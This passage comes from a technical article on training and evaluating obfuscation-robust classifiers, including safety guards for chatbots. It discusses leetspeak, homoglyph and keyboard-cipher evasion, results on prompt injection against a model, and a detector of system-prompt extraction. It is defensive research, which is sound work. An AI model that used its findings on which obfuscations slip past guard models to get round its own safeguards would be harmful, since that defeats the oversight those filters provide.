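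Training on spelling noise does little when the new text differs from the training data in other ways. Karpukhin and colleagues found no clear benefit on Reddit posts, where one translation direction gained half a point and the other lost half a point. They point to slang, new words and abbreviations such as "catho" for "catholique", which random edits don't imitate. A recent classifier result looks similar. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, added diacritics, leetspeak, typos and homoglyphs to the training data of Polish safety classifiers, then tested them on 520 adversarial prompts. Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category, went from 0.60 to 0.61 for one pretrained model, from 0.28 to 0.27 for another and from 0.16 to 0.21 for a third. The prompts differ from the training data largely because they are phrased as instructions to a chatbot, so they are a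 weak test of robustness to obfuscation.

### How many families

Training on more families of perturbations should make it more likely that one of them resembles the next one an abuser invents. The most detailed test of this idea used images. In *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (2023), Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues created 22 ways to disguise an image, such as overlaying icons or warping it. They kept three for testing and trained models on more than 60 subsets of the other 19.

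Even a fairly small model trained on all 19 training obfuscations classified between 81% and 94% of images correctly under each of them. Its accuracy under the three held-out obfuscations was 36%, 22% and 35%, and it classified only 5% of images correctly under all three. A larger model of the same type classified 7% correctly under all three.

Adding obfuscations one by one brought diminishing returns. Accuracy jumped when a new training obfuscation resembled a held-out one, and otherwise hardly changed. For example, training on images with shifted lines helped against a held-out colour-pattern overlay, and removing line shifts from the full set of training obfuscations lowered accuracy. Style transfer also helped against the overlay when used alone, but removing it from the full set made little difference because other obfuscations compensated. Some larger models with newer designs did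 far better without training on any obfuscated images. The best, a vision transformer, classified 62% of images correctly under all three held-out obfuscations.

Text may behave differently from images, since there are fewer ways to respell a word legibly than to disguise a photograph. But the pattern matches the spam result, which suggests adding new obfuscation mechanisms to the training data before adding more variants of existing ones.

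Training on more families can also lower accuracy on each one. In the French results above, the model trained on three kinds of noise had the best average, but it scored three to four points lower on each kind than the model trained on that kind alone. It also lost 5.5 points on clean text. The image models had no such loss on clean pictures, which made up half of their training weight.

Training on too many variants of each text can also hurt performance. Bremerman, Ren and May (2022), in *Machine Translation Robustness to Natural Asemantic Variation*, studied changes in wording that leave the translation the same. Training on all the variants of each sentence, often hundreds, made translations more consistent but lowered their quality. Training on ten random variants gave a better trade-off. Their synthetic variants also helped less than human-written ones.

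Another choice is how many families of perturbation to combine in one text. Belinkov and Bisk drew one kind of noise per sentence. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) combined two to four categories in each text. The categories included respelling by sound, look-alikes and reordered syllables. One multilingual classifier had an F1 score of 54 on this text after training on plain Korean, and 90 after training on obfuscated Korean. The training and test texts were obfuscated with the same rules, so the result shows that a classifier can learn dense mixtures but not that it can handle new ones. *Latent Undertow* (2026) applies each of four small edits to a training text with probability 0.5 and guarantees at least one, so some texts get one edit and others get several.

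### How much of each text to alter

Training on perturbed text requires choosing what share of the texts to alter and what share of the words or characters to alter within them. In *Camouflage Is All You Need*, Huertas-García, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2024) varied the share of texts, using the pyleetspeak generator to camouflage 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training texts in two classification tasks, detecting offensive tweets and detecting false claims about COVID-19. They did this for the pretrained models BERT, which is a common basis for classifiers, and Pythia and mBART, which are designed to generate text.

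Camouflaging up to 75% of BERT's training tweets did not lower its macro F1 on clean tweets, which was 0.78 without camouflage and between 0.78 and 0.80 with it. On the COVID-19 task, its score fell slightly, from 0.97 to 0.95 or 0.96, when 75% of the tweets were camouflaged. Pythia's score on clean tweets fell more, from 0.72 to 0.62, when 75% of its training tweets had fixed camouflage.

Camouflaging all the training text was risky. One version of BERT fell to 0.42 on clean tweets, and one version of Pythia fell to 0.34 on the COVID-19 task. A classifier that gives every text the same label scores 0.33 on two classes of equal size. But Lee and colleagues' multilingual classifier scored 96 on plain Korean after training only on obfuscated Korean, slightly better than after training on plain Korean. Keeping some clean text is still an easy precaution, and Stimberg and colleagues gave it half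 the weight.

Light noise leaves many words in a text intact. *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) alters about 10% of the characters in 30% of the training emails, to balance robustness against preserving meaning. At that rate, as with VIPER's lower setting, a five-letter insult stays unchanged more often than not, so the classifier can often ignore the altered words. Heavier camouflage also lowers scores more. BERT trained on clean text lost 6% of its score on tweets when pyleetspeak altered about 15% of the words at medium difficulty, and 13% when it altered about 65%. Pyleetspeak selects keywords rather than random words, so it is more likely to alter the words that matter.

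A perturbation is too strong for training if people can no longer read the text. For images, Stimberg and colleagues looked for the settings that fooled a strong model most, then inspected 50 images and weakened the obfuscation if more than two had become unrecognisable. The same check works for text, but it should also catch edits that turn one word into another. For example, deleting a letter can change "I will kill you" to "I will ill you", and training on that copy, still labelled as a threat, teaches the classifier that "ill" is threatening.

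### Fixed copies or fresh ones

A developer can alter the training texts once and reuse the copies, or alter them again in each epoch. Fresh copies should matter most for schemes with many possible outputs. When Gröndahl and colleagues added one altered copy of every text to each training set, retraining helped more against leetspeak than against typos. Averaged over the seven detectors, F1 was 0.65 on unaltered hate speech. Leetspeak reduced it to 0.22 and retraining restored it to 0.65, while typos reduced it to 0.38 and retraining raised it only to 0.59. They attribute the difference to the fixed leetspeak table, which always changes a word in the same way, so one copy includes the word's only leetspeak form but just one of its many possible typos.

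Huertas-García and colleagues compared the two methods. They tested on both their own camouflage and text from AugLy, the outside tool, which substitutes similar characters, inserts punctuation and changes fonts. The AugLy test mostly covers new tables within families the models had trained on. They report each model's percentage drop from its own clean score and conclude that fresh camouflage gives better resilience. However, a small percentage drop can make a poor model look good. The version of Pythia with fixed camouflage on all its training tweets lost 0% on AugLy text, but its clean score was only 0.43.

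Multiplying the clean scores by the reported drops gives the actual F1 scores on AugLy text. The table averages these F1 scores over the four camouflage shares from 10% to 75%.

| Model and task | No camouflage in training | Fixed camouflage | Fresh camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, tweets | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| BERT, COVID-19 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Pythia, tweets | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Pythia, COVID-19 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
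| mBART, tweets | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| mBART, COVID-19 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

On this measure, fresh camouflage made no difference for BERT and helped the other two models a little. Neither method helped much against the outside tool, and in two of the six rows both made things worse. The results are also noisy. With fixed camouflage, mBART's clean score on tweets was 0.73 at a share of 10%, 0.63 at 25% and 0.73 at 50%, which is hard to explain except by chance. The evidence that fresh copies improve transfer is weak, but they are still the sensible default because rule-based respelling takes little computing time and there is no sign that they do harm.

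Some recent work also makes the fresh copies harder to classify. For each text in a training step, *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) randomly picks one of six edits, including deletion, phonetic replacement and Cyrillic substitution. It generates every single-character variant of that edit and selects from them. For another part of each batch, it makes small changes to the input vectors instead. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) classes vector changes that aim to increase the model's error as regularisation that adds no altered text to the training data. These changes may be a poor substitute for real respellings, since training against similarly small pixel changes reduced robustness to obfuscation in the image benchmark.

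### A recipe for a toxicity classifier

Suppose a developer has 20,000 comments, 1,000 of them abusive, and wants to fine-tune a model like BERT for five epochs. The figures below are reasonable starting values, but no study has shown them to be optimal.

1. Choose four training families with different mechanisms: look-alike substitution (several leetspeak tables and some homoglyphs), added or deleted letters, reordered letters, and added or removed separators such as spaces and full stops. Set aside phonetic respelling and one leetspeak table for testing, and don't use them for tuning either.

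2. In each epoch, leave a random half of the comments clean and alter the other half. Use the same rate for abusive and harmless comments, so that odd spelling doesn't predict the label.

3. Draw one family for each altered comment, and add a second family in a quarter of cases. Each family then gets at least 2,500 comments per epoch, about 125 of them abusive. With twelve families, the second figure would fall to about 42, which is a practical reason not to add near-duplicates.

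4. Vary the share of altered words between 15% and 65%, with a minimum of one word, and alter every word in about a tenth of the altered comments. Otherwise, the classifier can nearly always rely on an intact word.

5. Read 50 altered comments from each family before training. If more than two are unreadable or have changed their meaning, reduce the intensity.

6. Generate new alterations in every epoch. Two comments might then appear as follows:

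| Epoch | Abusive comment | Harmless comment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | what a pathetic idiot | what a f4nt4st1c idea |
| 2 | what a p@th3tic idiot | what a fantastic idea |
| 3 | what a pathetic i.d.i.o.t | what a fantsatic idea |
| 4 | what a pathetic idiot | waht a f.a.n.t.a.s.t.i.c idea |
| 5 | what a pthetic id1ot | what a fantastic idea |

7. Train a comparison model on clean text only, for the same number of steps, so that extra training doesn't pass for robustness. Repeat both runs with about five random seeds, as Stimberg and colleagues did, because differences of a few points can easily be chance.

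8. Retrain with one family left out at a time, and compare scores on a validation set that contains only the four training families. If removing a family changes nothing, even on its own examples, the others already cover it, and its share of the training data can go to a mechanism that the mixture lacks.

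## Holding out whole families

Suppose the toxicity classifier from the recipe above catches 85% of the insults in a test set of phonetic respellings, a family absent from its training data. That figure alone doesn't measure transfer. If the classifier would have caught 84% with no augmentation, and 98% with phonetic respellings in its training data, then training on the other families added one percentage point out of a possible 14. A tester needs all three figures, from models that differ only in which obfuscation families they were trained on.

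Evaluations often don't hold out whole families of obfuscation. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a guard model for Russian and English text whose training data includes 38,729 obfuscated rows. Its developers made these rows with eight transformations, including leetspeak and zero-width characters. They kept the test rows out of training but trained the model on all eight transformations.

### The protocol

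The design needs three models. The clean model trains on unaltered text only. The leave-out model also trains on every family except the target, which is the family under test. The full model trains on every family, including the target. If their accuracies on the target family are C, L and F, the two measures of transfer introduced earlier are:

- transfer gap = F − L
- recovered share = (L − C) ÷ (F − C)

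In the phonetic example, the gap is 13 points and the recovered share is 1 ÷ 14, or 7%. The following steps stop other differences between the models from distorting these numbers.

1. Split the source texts before altering any of them. If "what a pathetic idiot" goes into the training set, every respelled copy of it must stay out of the test set, because the classifier could recognise the sentence from its first three words. Near-duplicates also belong on the same side of the split. Spammers often send one template with different names and links, so a random split would put versions of the same message on both sides.

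2. List the families and the schemes in each one before training. Check too that each scheme can reach the classifier in practice.

3. Train the three models from the same starting weights, with the same learning rate and number of steps. When a family is removed, fill its place. The recipe alters 10,000 comments per epoch and divides them among four families, so the leave-out model would get about 3,333 from each remaining family instead of 2,500. The clean model would get unaltered copies.

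4. Choose the settings without using the target family. This includes the learning rate, the stopping point, the intensity of the alterations and the threshold for flagging a message. If a tester looks at the target scores and then changes the recipe, that family has become part of tuning, and the next test needs a different one.

5. Repeat every run with several random seeds, using the same seeds for all three models.

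6. Rotate the target, so that each family is held out once. The clean and full models can serve every rotation. Four families therefore need six models, or 30 training runs with five seeds.

Steps 4 and 6 can conflict. If the developer chose the settings on a validation set with all four families, each family held out in the rotation has already influenced those settings. To avoid this, the developer can fix the settings beforehand or tune each leave-out model using only the three families it trains on. Phonetic respelling is still available for a final test because the recipe set it aside from the start.

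Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, followed several of these rules unusually strictly. They attacked Laya, a model that takes a text and picks one of several options. They divided the attacks into "build" families, which the defences could use, and held-out families, and wrote every family before running anything. One defence was a filter that rewrites suspicious text. They froze its code and recorded a digital fingerprint of it before producing any held-out result. They also fine-tuned Laya on the build families and compared it with a control given the same number of unaltered rows. They acknowledge that the people who wrote the filter knew the held-out families existed, and they did not run the second seed they had planned.

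Their split is less strict for character edits than for injected sentences. The build families include Cyrillic look-alikes and zero-width spaces, while the held-out "Unicode tricks" include Greek look-alikes, soft hyphens and invisible joiners. Many held-out edits therefore use a trained mechanism with new characters, which should make transfer easier. Yet fine-tuning on the build families reduced the share of correct answers lost to character edits only from 25% to 20%, relative to the control. The same training reduced the success of held-out injected sentences from 33% to 3%.

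Results like the one for character edits are a reason not to report the gap alone. If training on a family barely helps even against that family, the full and leave-out models will both score close to the clean model, and the gap will be small because there was little robustness to transfer.

Family averages can also hide the schemes an attacker would choose. Across five wordings of one held-out injection, the success rate against the same version of Laya ranged from 27% to 45%. Khan and P also simulated an attacker who tries 34 held-out strings on each item and keeps the best. With the frozen filter in place, the average string succeeded 18% of the time, but the best string for each item succeeded 84% of the time. Someone testing respellings can likewise generate several versions of each test message and report both the average success rate and how often at least one version gets through.

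The choice of comparison model also matters. In their leave-one-out study, Eger and Benz compared the leave-out model with one trained only on the tested attack. They call that second model an unrealistic upper bound, because a defender would have to know the attack in advance. Its whole training mixture also differs from the leave-out model's, whereas a full model, trained on every attack, would differ only by including the tested one.

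With that caveat, their average gains imply a recovered share of 75% (9 ÷ 12) for toxic comments and 25% (4 ÷ 16) for part-of-speech tagging. The model and nearly all the attacks were the same, so most of the difference probably comes from the task. A toxicity classifier can often rely on the words left intact, but a tagger has to label the altered words themselves. The 75% therefore doesn't measure how much of an ability to read respelled words carried over.

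### A spam filter trained on two attacks

The text-message study by Salman and colleagues comes close to this protocol and gives enough numbers to calculate both measures. They used a dataset of about 67,000 messages and trained a small version of BERT, with 28.8 million parameters, for one epoch.

They tested nine attacks. Six edit the visible text by inserting a space, inserting a letter, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, replacing a character with a similar-looking one (such as 0 for o), or replacing a word with a related one. The other three use Unicode: invisible characters, homoglyphs, and control characters that reverse the displayed order of text.

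The clean model trained on unaltered messages. The full model's training data also included copies of 10% of the spam, altered by all the attacks. A third model's data included only the copies with inserted letters or invisible characters, so it was not trained on the other seven attacks. The other training settings were the same for all three models.

The table gives the percentage of altered spam that each model caught. The tests contain no harmless messages, so false alarms don't affect these scores. The researchers altered only spam in training too.

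| Unseen attack | Clean model | Two-attack model | Full model | Transfer gap (points) | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted space | 94.1 | 96.4 | 98.7 | 2.3 | 50% |
| Deleted letter | 95.2 | 98.5 | 98.7 | 0.2 | 94% |
| Swapped letters | 95.9 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 0.3 | 92% |
| Similar character | 96.4 | 99.5 | 99.2 | −0.3 | 111% |
| Replaced word | 97.2 | 99.2 | 98.9 | −0.3 | 118% |
| Reordering | 86.5 | 94.2 | 98.2 | 4.0 | 66% |
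| Homoglyphs | 41.3 | 79.7 | 99.5 | 19.8 | 66% |

Training on inserted letters and invisible characters nearly doubled accuracy on homoglyphs but left it well short of the full model's. The gaps were small on the five attacks that edit visible text, and Salman and colleagues call the robustness "class-bounded" because of this contrast.

One of the seven attacks, which uses a reordering character, isn't a practical threat to text messaging. When the researchers tried to send ten messages per attack type to an Android phone and an iPhone, the messaging app corrupted that character before it could be sent. Invisible characters and homoglyphs arrived intact.

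The study departs from the protocol in three ways. One is that the full model was trained on seven more attacks than the two-attack model, so the 19.8-point gap reflects adding homoglyphs together with six other attacks. The gap might have been smaller for a model trained on everything except homoglyphs.

The full model probably also trained on more altered text. Ten percent of the training spam is about 2,100 messages. If each message went through every attack, the full model trained on about 19,000 altered copies and the two-attack model on about 4,200.

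The paper gives two accounts of where the altered training messages came from. In one passage they are a 10% sample of the spam in the test set, and in another they come from the training set. If the first account is right for the full model, its training data would have included altered copies of about 30 of the 300 messages used for the attack tests, which would raise its scores and make the gaps look larger. The researchers state that none of the two-attack model's training copies came from those 300 messages.

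### Why the two measures disagree

The transfer gap makes homoglyphs look much worse than inserted spaces, at 19.8 points against 2.3. The recovered share reverses the order: 38.4 ÷ 58.2, or 66%, for homoglyphs and 2.3 ÷ 4.6, or 50%, for spaces. Rearranging the two formulas shows how both can be true:

transfer gap = (1 − recovered share) × (F − C)

F − C is the improvement available from full training. Homoglyphs reduced the clean model's accuracy from 99.0% on unaltered spam to 41.3%, and full training could improve on that by 58.2 points. Recovering two thirds of that improvement still left a large gap. Inserted spaces did little damage, so only 4.6 points were available. The gap there could have exceeded 4.6 points only if training on the other attacks had made the classifier worse.

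The gap is useful to an operator who wants to know how much more spam will get through. The recovered share adjusts for how damaging the attack was, so it is more useful for judging whether robustness transferred.

The "class-bounded" conclusion depends heavily on the gap. Each of the five visible-text attacks had only 1.7 to 4.6 points of available improvement, so small gaps were almost guaranteed. It is fairer to compare the total gain in each class with the total available. The two-attack model gained 14.0 of the 16.2 points available on the visible-text attacks (86%) and 46.1 of the 69.9 available on homoglyphs and reordering (66%). Transfer was probably better within the visible-text class, but it was also substantial outside it.

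The two classes also differ in strength. In the visible-text attacks, Salman and colleagues changed at most one character per keyword, and only in the 500 most frequent spam keywords. The only limit they state for homoglyphs is that readers shouldn't notice the change. The similar-character attack also replaces letters with look-alikes, but the clean model lost only 2.6 points to it. Homoglyphs may therefore have been harder because of their encoding, or because the attack altered more of each message. Limiting homoglyphs to one per keyword would help separate these explanations.

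The visible-text class isn't very uniform either. Replacing a word with a related one doesn't misspell anything, so it has little in common with inserting a letter. Good performance on both doesn't show that the model learned one general way to handle altered spelling.

Recovered shares from different classifiers aren't directly comparable either, because the share depends on the clean model's score. The study's LSTM, an older type of neural network, caught 72.4% of homoglyph spam without adversarial training. If BERT had started from 72.4% and its other two scores had stayed the same, its recovered share would have been 27% instead of 66%. Publishing C, L and F alongside both measures lets readers check for this.

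### What one run on 300 messages can show

Salman and colleagues say they generated the test attacks from 300 spam messages. The table below uses that number to give approximate 95% intervals, treating the three models' scores as independent. Because the models were tested on the same messages, a paired analysis might give narrower intervals, but it would require the results for each message.

| Measure | Homoglyphs | Inserted space |
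|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 41.3% (36% to 47%) | 94.1% (91% to 96%) |
| Two-attack model | 79.7% (75% to 84%) | 96.4% (94% to 98%) |
| Full model | 99.5% (98% to 100%) | 98.7% (97% to 99%) |
| Transfer gap | 19.8 points (15 to 25) | 2.3 points (−0.3 to 5.2) |
| Recovered share | 66% (57% to 75%) | 50% (roughly 0% to 100%) |

The homoglyph gap is much too large to come from the choice of test messages. The recovered share for inserted spaces is close to uninformative because the models missed so few messages, about 18 for the clean model, 11 for the two-attack model and 4 for the full model. If the two-attack model had caught three more, the share would have been 71%. The finding that homoglyphs transferred better than spaces is therefore very uncertain.

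The test-set size is also in some doubt. With 300 messages, a percentage rounded to one decimal place must end in 0, 3 or 7. The clean BERT model has ten scores, including the one on unaltered spam, and eight of them end in other digits. All ten are possible with a test set of 392 messages, and so are all but one of the two-decimal scores given for the ensembles in the attack tests. For example, an ensemble's 84.95% on homoglyphs is 333 out of 392.

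However, the two-attack model's 79.7% on homoglyphs is possible with 300 messages (239 caught) but not with 392, where the nearest possible scores are 79.6% and 79.8%. Its 94.2% on reordering is not possible with either number. These mismatches may be rounding or copying errors, but the models may also have been tested on different sets. If every test used 392 messages, the intervals would be about an eighth narrower, and the interval for the spacing gap would still begin at about zero.

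Altering all 5,000 spam messages in the study's main test set would have reduced the margin of error on the spacing gap to about 0.6 points.

None of these intervals covers variation between training runs. The paper lists a single random seed, 42, and reports no repeated runs. Results on invisible characters suggest that this variation could matter. Both augmented models had trained on invisible characters, yet the two-attack model caught 98.7% of spam altered this way and the full model 94.6%, compared with 94.9% for the clean model.

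The full model's score is therefore not an upper bound. The model may have learned less about invisible characters because it had more attacks to learn, much as Belinkov and Bisk's mixed-noise translation model lost a few points on each kind of noise. The run may also have been unlucky. If one run can fall four points short on an attack it was trained on, the study can't distinguish a gap of 0.2 points from one of 2.3.

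The recovered share is meaningless in this case. The formula gives 3.8 ÷ −0.3, or about −1,270%, even though the two-attack model did well. Shares above 100%, such as those for similar characters and replaced words, are a milder version of the same problem. The recovered share is worth calculating only when F is clearly higher than C across several seeds. Otherwise, it is better to report the three scores alone.

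### A near-perfect score on unseen families

A leave-one-family-out test can also produce a score so high that it raises doubts about the test. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, which detects attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. These attacks don't depend on respelling, but the evaluation raises the same questions about transfer.

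AdvGuard first checks each query separately. It then links the query to the most similar earlier one in the session, if the two are similar enough. An attacker who keeps rewording a request creates a growing cluster of linked queries. A statistical test picks out unusually strong clusters, and a neural network classifies them from the pattern of links and the similarity values.

The researchers used four attack families, each based on a published method. In each round, they excluded one family from training and validation, then tested on about 2,000 clusters, half of them attacks. AdvGuard caught every attack from three of the families and 99.9% from the fourth, missing about one attack in 4,000 overall. It had no false positives, but with only about 1,000 harmless clusters per round, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

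Nayan and colleagues report no scores for a clean or full model on the same clusters, so it is unclear whether this counts as transfer. In their main tests, which did not hold out families, AdvGuard caught between 91.1% and 100% of attack queries, with false-positive rates of up to 3.4%. A detector has no obvious reason to perform better on unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones, so the leave-one-out test was probably easier. Testing a full model on the same clusters could confirm this.

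Training may also have had little room to improve detection. Without the neural network, the statistical test caught at least 99.7% of attacks mixed into three sets of ordinary conversations, with false-positive rates between 0% and 6.7%. The test looks for outliers and doesn't learn from examples of attacks, so if it does as well on the leave-one-out clusters, near-perfect detection of a new family requires no transfer from the other three. A respelling test has the same flaw if it holds out zero-width characters and the tokeniser deletes them, because the clean model would already get a perfect score.

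The four families may not be distinct in the network's input, which contains similarity values and links but not the words of the queries. Methods that produce very different wording can still create similar clusters if they all send many variations of one request. If methods were grouped by mechanism, these could count as one family, and holding one out would resemble holding out one leetspeak table while training on three others. Comparing the clusters from each method before training would show how different they are.

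Nayan and colleagues divided one pool of harmless prompts into training, validation and test sets, so the network was tested on the same kinds of harmless text it was trained on. It could have learned what clusters from that pool look like and treated everything else as an attack. It would then catch every new attack family, but it would also flag harmless users whose conversations look different. Holding out a source of harmless text along with each attack family would show whether this happens.

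A large number of test clusters can also come from a small number of attacks. In another experiment, the researchers built their graphs by adding queries one at a time. If they counted successive stages of one growing cluster as separate examples in this experiment, the 1,000 attack clusters in each round would contain far fewer independent attacks. As with respelled messages, the remedy is to split the original sessions first and calculate the intervals from the number of sessions.

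## Testing new substitution tables within a trained family

People whose messages get blocked rarely need a new kind of obfuscation to evade the filter. If it catches "1d10t", they can switch to another substitution table in the same family and write "!d!øt". Holding out whole families doesn't test whether a classifier can handle this switch, because the look-alike tables are then either all in the training data or all excluded from it.

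### How a family can be covered and still be mostly unseen

With 20 look-alikes for each of the 26 letters, as in VIPER, a classifier that learns what each character stands for needs only 520 pairs of letter and look-alike (26 × 20). The number of possible substitution tables, 20²⁶ or about 7 × 10³³, therefore overstates the problem.

But training usually covers only some of those pairs. Suppose a developer trains on five tables with no pairs in common, covering 130 pairs, a quarter of the total. If an abuser then draws a table at random, the chance that all four different letters in "idiot" get familiar replacements is 0.25⁴, or 0.4%. The chance that at least one does is 68%. The developer can truthfully claim to have trained on look-alike substitution, even though nearly every new table will contain characters the classifier wasn't trained on.

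A new table can also consist entirely of substitutions that the classifier saw in training. If one training table has 1 for i and 0 for o, and another has ! for i and ø for o, then a table that turns "idiot" into "1d1øt" matches neither but takes one substitution from each. Testers should therefore keep some look-alike characters out of training and build the test tables from those.

### Crossing characters with words

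A classifier may depend on which words the developer chose to obfuscate as well as on the substitute characters, so the test should hold out some of each. Dividing both words and characters into training and held-out sets gives four kinds of test message. In the examples below, the training characters for i, o, a and e are 1, ø, 4 and €, and the held-out characters are !, 0, @ and 3.

| | Words obfuscated in training | Words seen only in plain spelling |
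|---|---|---|
| Trained characters | what a p4th€t1c 1d1øt | what a wørthl€ss mørøn |
| New characters | what a p@th3t!c !d!0t | what a w0rthl3ss m0r0n |

A few precautions make the four scores easier to interpret:

- Split each letter's look-alikes within each type, so that digits, symbols, accented letters and Cyrillic letters appear on both sides. If all the Cyrillic characters end up in the test, a low score may reflect the change of alphabet.
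- Run the characters through the tokeniser first, and leave out accented letters if it strips accents.
- Keep a character on one side even if it can replace two letters. If 1 stands for i in training and l in the test, the test character is familiar but its meaning has changed.
- Keep related words together. If "idiot" is in the training half, "idiots" and "idiotic" belong there too.
- As before, alter every informative word in the test messages. Take all of those words from the same half, so that the classifier can't rely on a familiar one.
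- Swap the halves and train again. "Moron" may simply be easier to recognise than "idiot", and pretraining has probably made 0 for o more familiar than ø.

The scores also need a baseline that can only memorise. A program can store every altered spelling in the training data alongside its original word. It restores the original word wherever one of those spellings appears in a test message, leaves other spellings unchanged, and passes the message to the clean model.

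This baseline may not be perfect on trained words with trained characters. The training table can change three letters in "idiot", which allows seven altered spellings if the developer's program leaves some letters plain. The training copies may not include all seven.

### An illustrative result

In this invented example, the tester has 400 abusive messages of each kind and sets every model's threshold at a 1% false-positive rate. The clean model catches 30% of each kind. A full model, trained on both halves of the characters and of the words, catches 94%. The developer's classifier was trained only on the training halves.

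| Altered words | Characters | Lookup baseline | Developer's classifier | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | 85% | 92% | 97% |
| New | Trained | 30% | 78% | 75% |
| Trained | New | 30% | 50% | 31% |
| New | New | 30% | 41% | 17% |

An evaluation on held-out rows would give a score close to 92%, which is less impressive than it looks because a list of remembered spellings gets 85%.

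The 78% is better evidence of learning. The lookup baseline gains nothing on those words, so the classifier must have learned something that carries over between words. Unless it is just flagging odd-looking text, it has probably learned what the trained characters stand for.

When both the characters and the words are new, the classifier gains only 11 of the 64 available points. That gain is uncertain, because with 400 messages the 95% interval is about 4 to 18 points. The classifier does somewhat better on trained words with new characters, perhaps because it has learned to recognise "idiot", for example, from the unsubstituted d and t.

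Scores of 92%, 90%, 35% and 32%, in the same order, would instead mean that the classifier had learned its table thoroughly and needed training on more substitute characters. Scores of 92%, 45%, 42% and 33% would mean that it had memorised many of its spellings, and that the developer's time would be better spent obfuscating a wider range of words.

### A keyboard cipher that differed by a few letters

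A small difference between training and test tables may have greatly affected *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, the Russian and English guard model. Its developers fine-tuned a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters to answer "safe" or "unsafe". They used 464,092 training examples, about 60% of them Russian, and obfuscated both harmful and harmless ones.

One of their eight transformations imitates someone typing Russian with the keyboard set to English. Each Cyrillic letter becomes the character on the same key, so "привет" ("hello") becomes "ghbdtn". This is a substitution table, although the replacements don't look like the originals.

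The developers' training and test versions of this table didn't match. The test version turned ё into a backtick but left б, ж, х, ъ and ю unchanged, while an earlier training version turned these letters into punctuation. Because б shares a key with the comma on a standard keyboard, "бомба" ("bomb") would have been ",jv,f" in training and "бjvбf" in the test.

The build trained on the mismatched version missed 67.5% of harmful requests under this transformation. The developers then made the two versions match and rebalanced the obfuscated training data. The released build missed 12.5%. The test has about 345 harmful requests per transformation, so misses fell from roughly 230 to 43, far more than sampling error could explain.

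It is harder to know how much of this improvement came from the table. The developers point out that the builds differ in other ways too, so the comparison shows the direction of the change but is not a controlled ablation, which would change only one component. The mismatched letters probably don't account for the whole difference, since they make up only about 4% of ordinary Russian text, and words without them, such as "привет", are the same in both versions.

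However, rebalancing doesn't seem to explain the improvement. The build just before that step missed only 6.1%, so rebalancing roughly doubled the misses while reducing false alarms. Most of the improvement came earlier, when the developers aligned the tables, but they may have changed other things at that stage.

In a separate experiment on an earlier series of builds, they removed the keyboard transformation from training. The miss rate under that transformation rose from 35.7% to 62.6%, so training on the other obfuscations was a poor substitute. The 62.6% is close to the 67.5% from the mismatched build. The builds are too different for a firm conclusion, but training on a slightly wrong table may have been little better than not training on the family.

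The training table now matches the test table, so the 12.5% does not measure transfer. Real keyboards also produce punctuation for б, ж, х, ъ and ю, so the version the developers dropped from training was probably closer to what people would type. Testing on a third version kept out of training would show whether the guard can handle small changes to the table.

In the same evaluation, the guard handled one new scheme much better. Its developers had trained it on random capitals but not on text entirely in capitals. It missed 7.0% of harmful requests in all capitals, compared with 13.6% in random capitals and 4.1% in plain text. All capitals is a new rule, but it uses substitutions the guard had already seen in random capitals, such as "И" for "и". It is also common in ordinary writing, which makes it an easy test.

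### New homoglyphs every year

Substitution tables also change outside experiments. *The Lies Characters Tell* (Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu, 2025) examined a dataset of offensive tweets containing homoglyphs and found that every year from 2009 to 2022 included homoglyphs that hadn't appeared in the dataset before.

This shows that a fixed substitution table goes out of date, but not how quickly it stops being useful. A year with more tweets in the dataset will tend to contain more rare characters, and the yearly counts don't show how many tweets used the new characters. If nearly everyone still used the same few Cyrillic letters, an old table would catch most of the abuse.

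Obfuscated spellings vary considerably even within a small sample. In 1,000 of the tweets, Cooper and colleagues found 2,433 obfuscated spellings of 982 words, or about two and a half per word. In 172 of the spellings, every character was a homoglyph, leaving no plain letters to help identify the word.

They also tested four hate-speech detectors on 700 tweets, before and after training them on tweets from the dataset. They evaluated the trained versions with five-fold cross-validation, which trains a model on four fifths of the data and tests it on the remaining fifth, repeating until each fifth has been used for testing. The table shows F1 scores averaged across the four detectors.

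| Tweets used | Existing detectors | After training on the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Homoglyphs replaced by hand with Latin letters | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Original homoglyphs | 0.40 | 0.83 |

Training on homoglyphs raised the average score by 0.43. Some of this gain probably came from getting used to the dataset, since training also raised the score by 0.27 on tweets without homoglyphs. The gap between tweets with and without homoglyphs is more informative. It fell from 0.26 to about 0.10, so training offset much of the damage but not all of it.

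But the detectors were mostly tested on characters they had seen in training. Cross-validation holds out only rows, so a homoglyph that appears in several tweets will usually be in both the training and test sets. A better test of new tables would train on tweets up to, say, 2018 and score later tweets separately by whether they contain a homoglyph absent from the training years. Unlike a random split of characters, this would follow the order in which people adopted them.

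### When entrants already have the table

*GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a shared task, a competition in which teams work on the same problem and data. The teams had to distinguish machine-written text from human writing. Homoglyphs were the hardest of the 11 attacks, with an average true-positive rate of 49.2% at a 5% false-positive rate, followed by paraphrasing at 60.6% and synonym replacement at 61.3%. The homoglyph result may look like further evidence that new characters are hard for classifiers.

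However, the entrants had the code for all the attacks and could generate as many examples as they liked. Since they could train on the table's substitutions, the competition tested how well detectors handle a known scheme.

The 49.2% also describes very few of the individual systems. It is the plain average of 26 detectors, 22 of them competition entries and four of them baselines supplied by the organisers. Their scores on homoglyphs ranged from 0.4% to 97.3%:

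| Detection rate on homoglyphs | Number of detectors |
|---|---|
| 84% to 98% | 9 |
| 41% to 69% | 4 |
| Below 38% | 13 |

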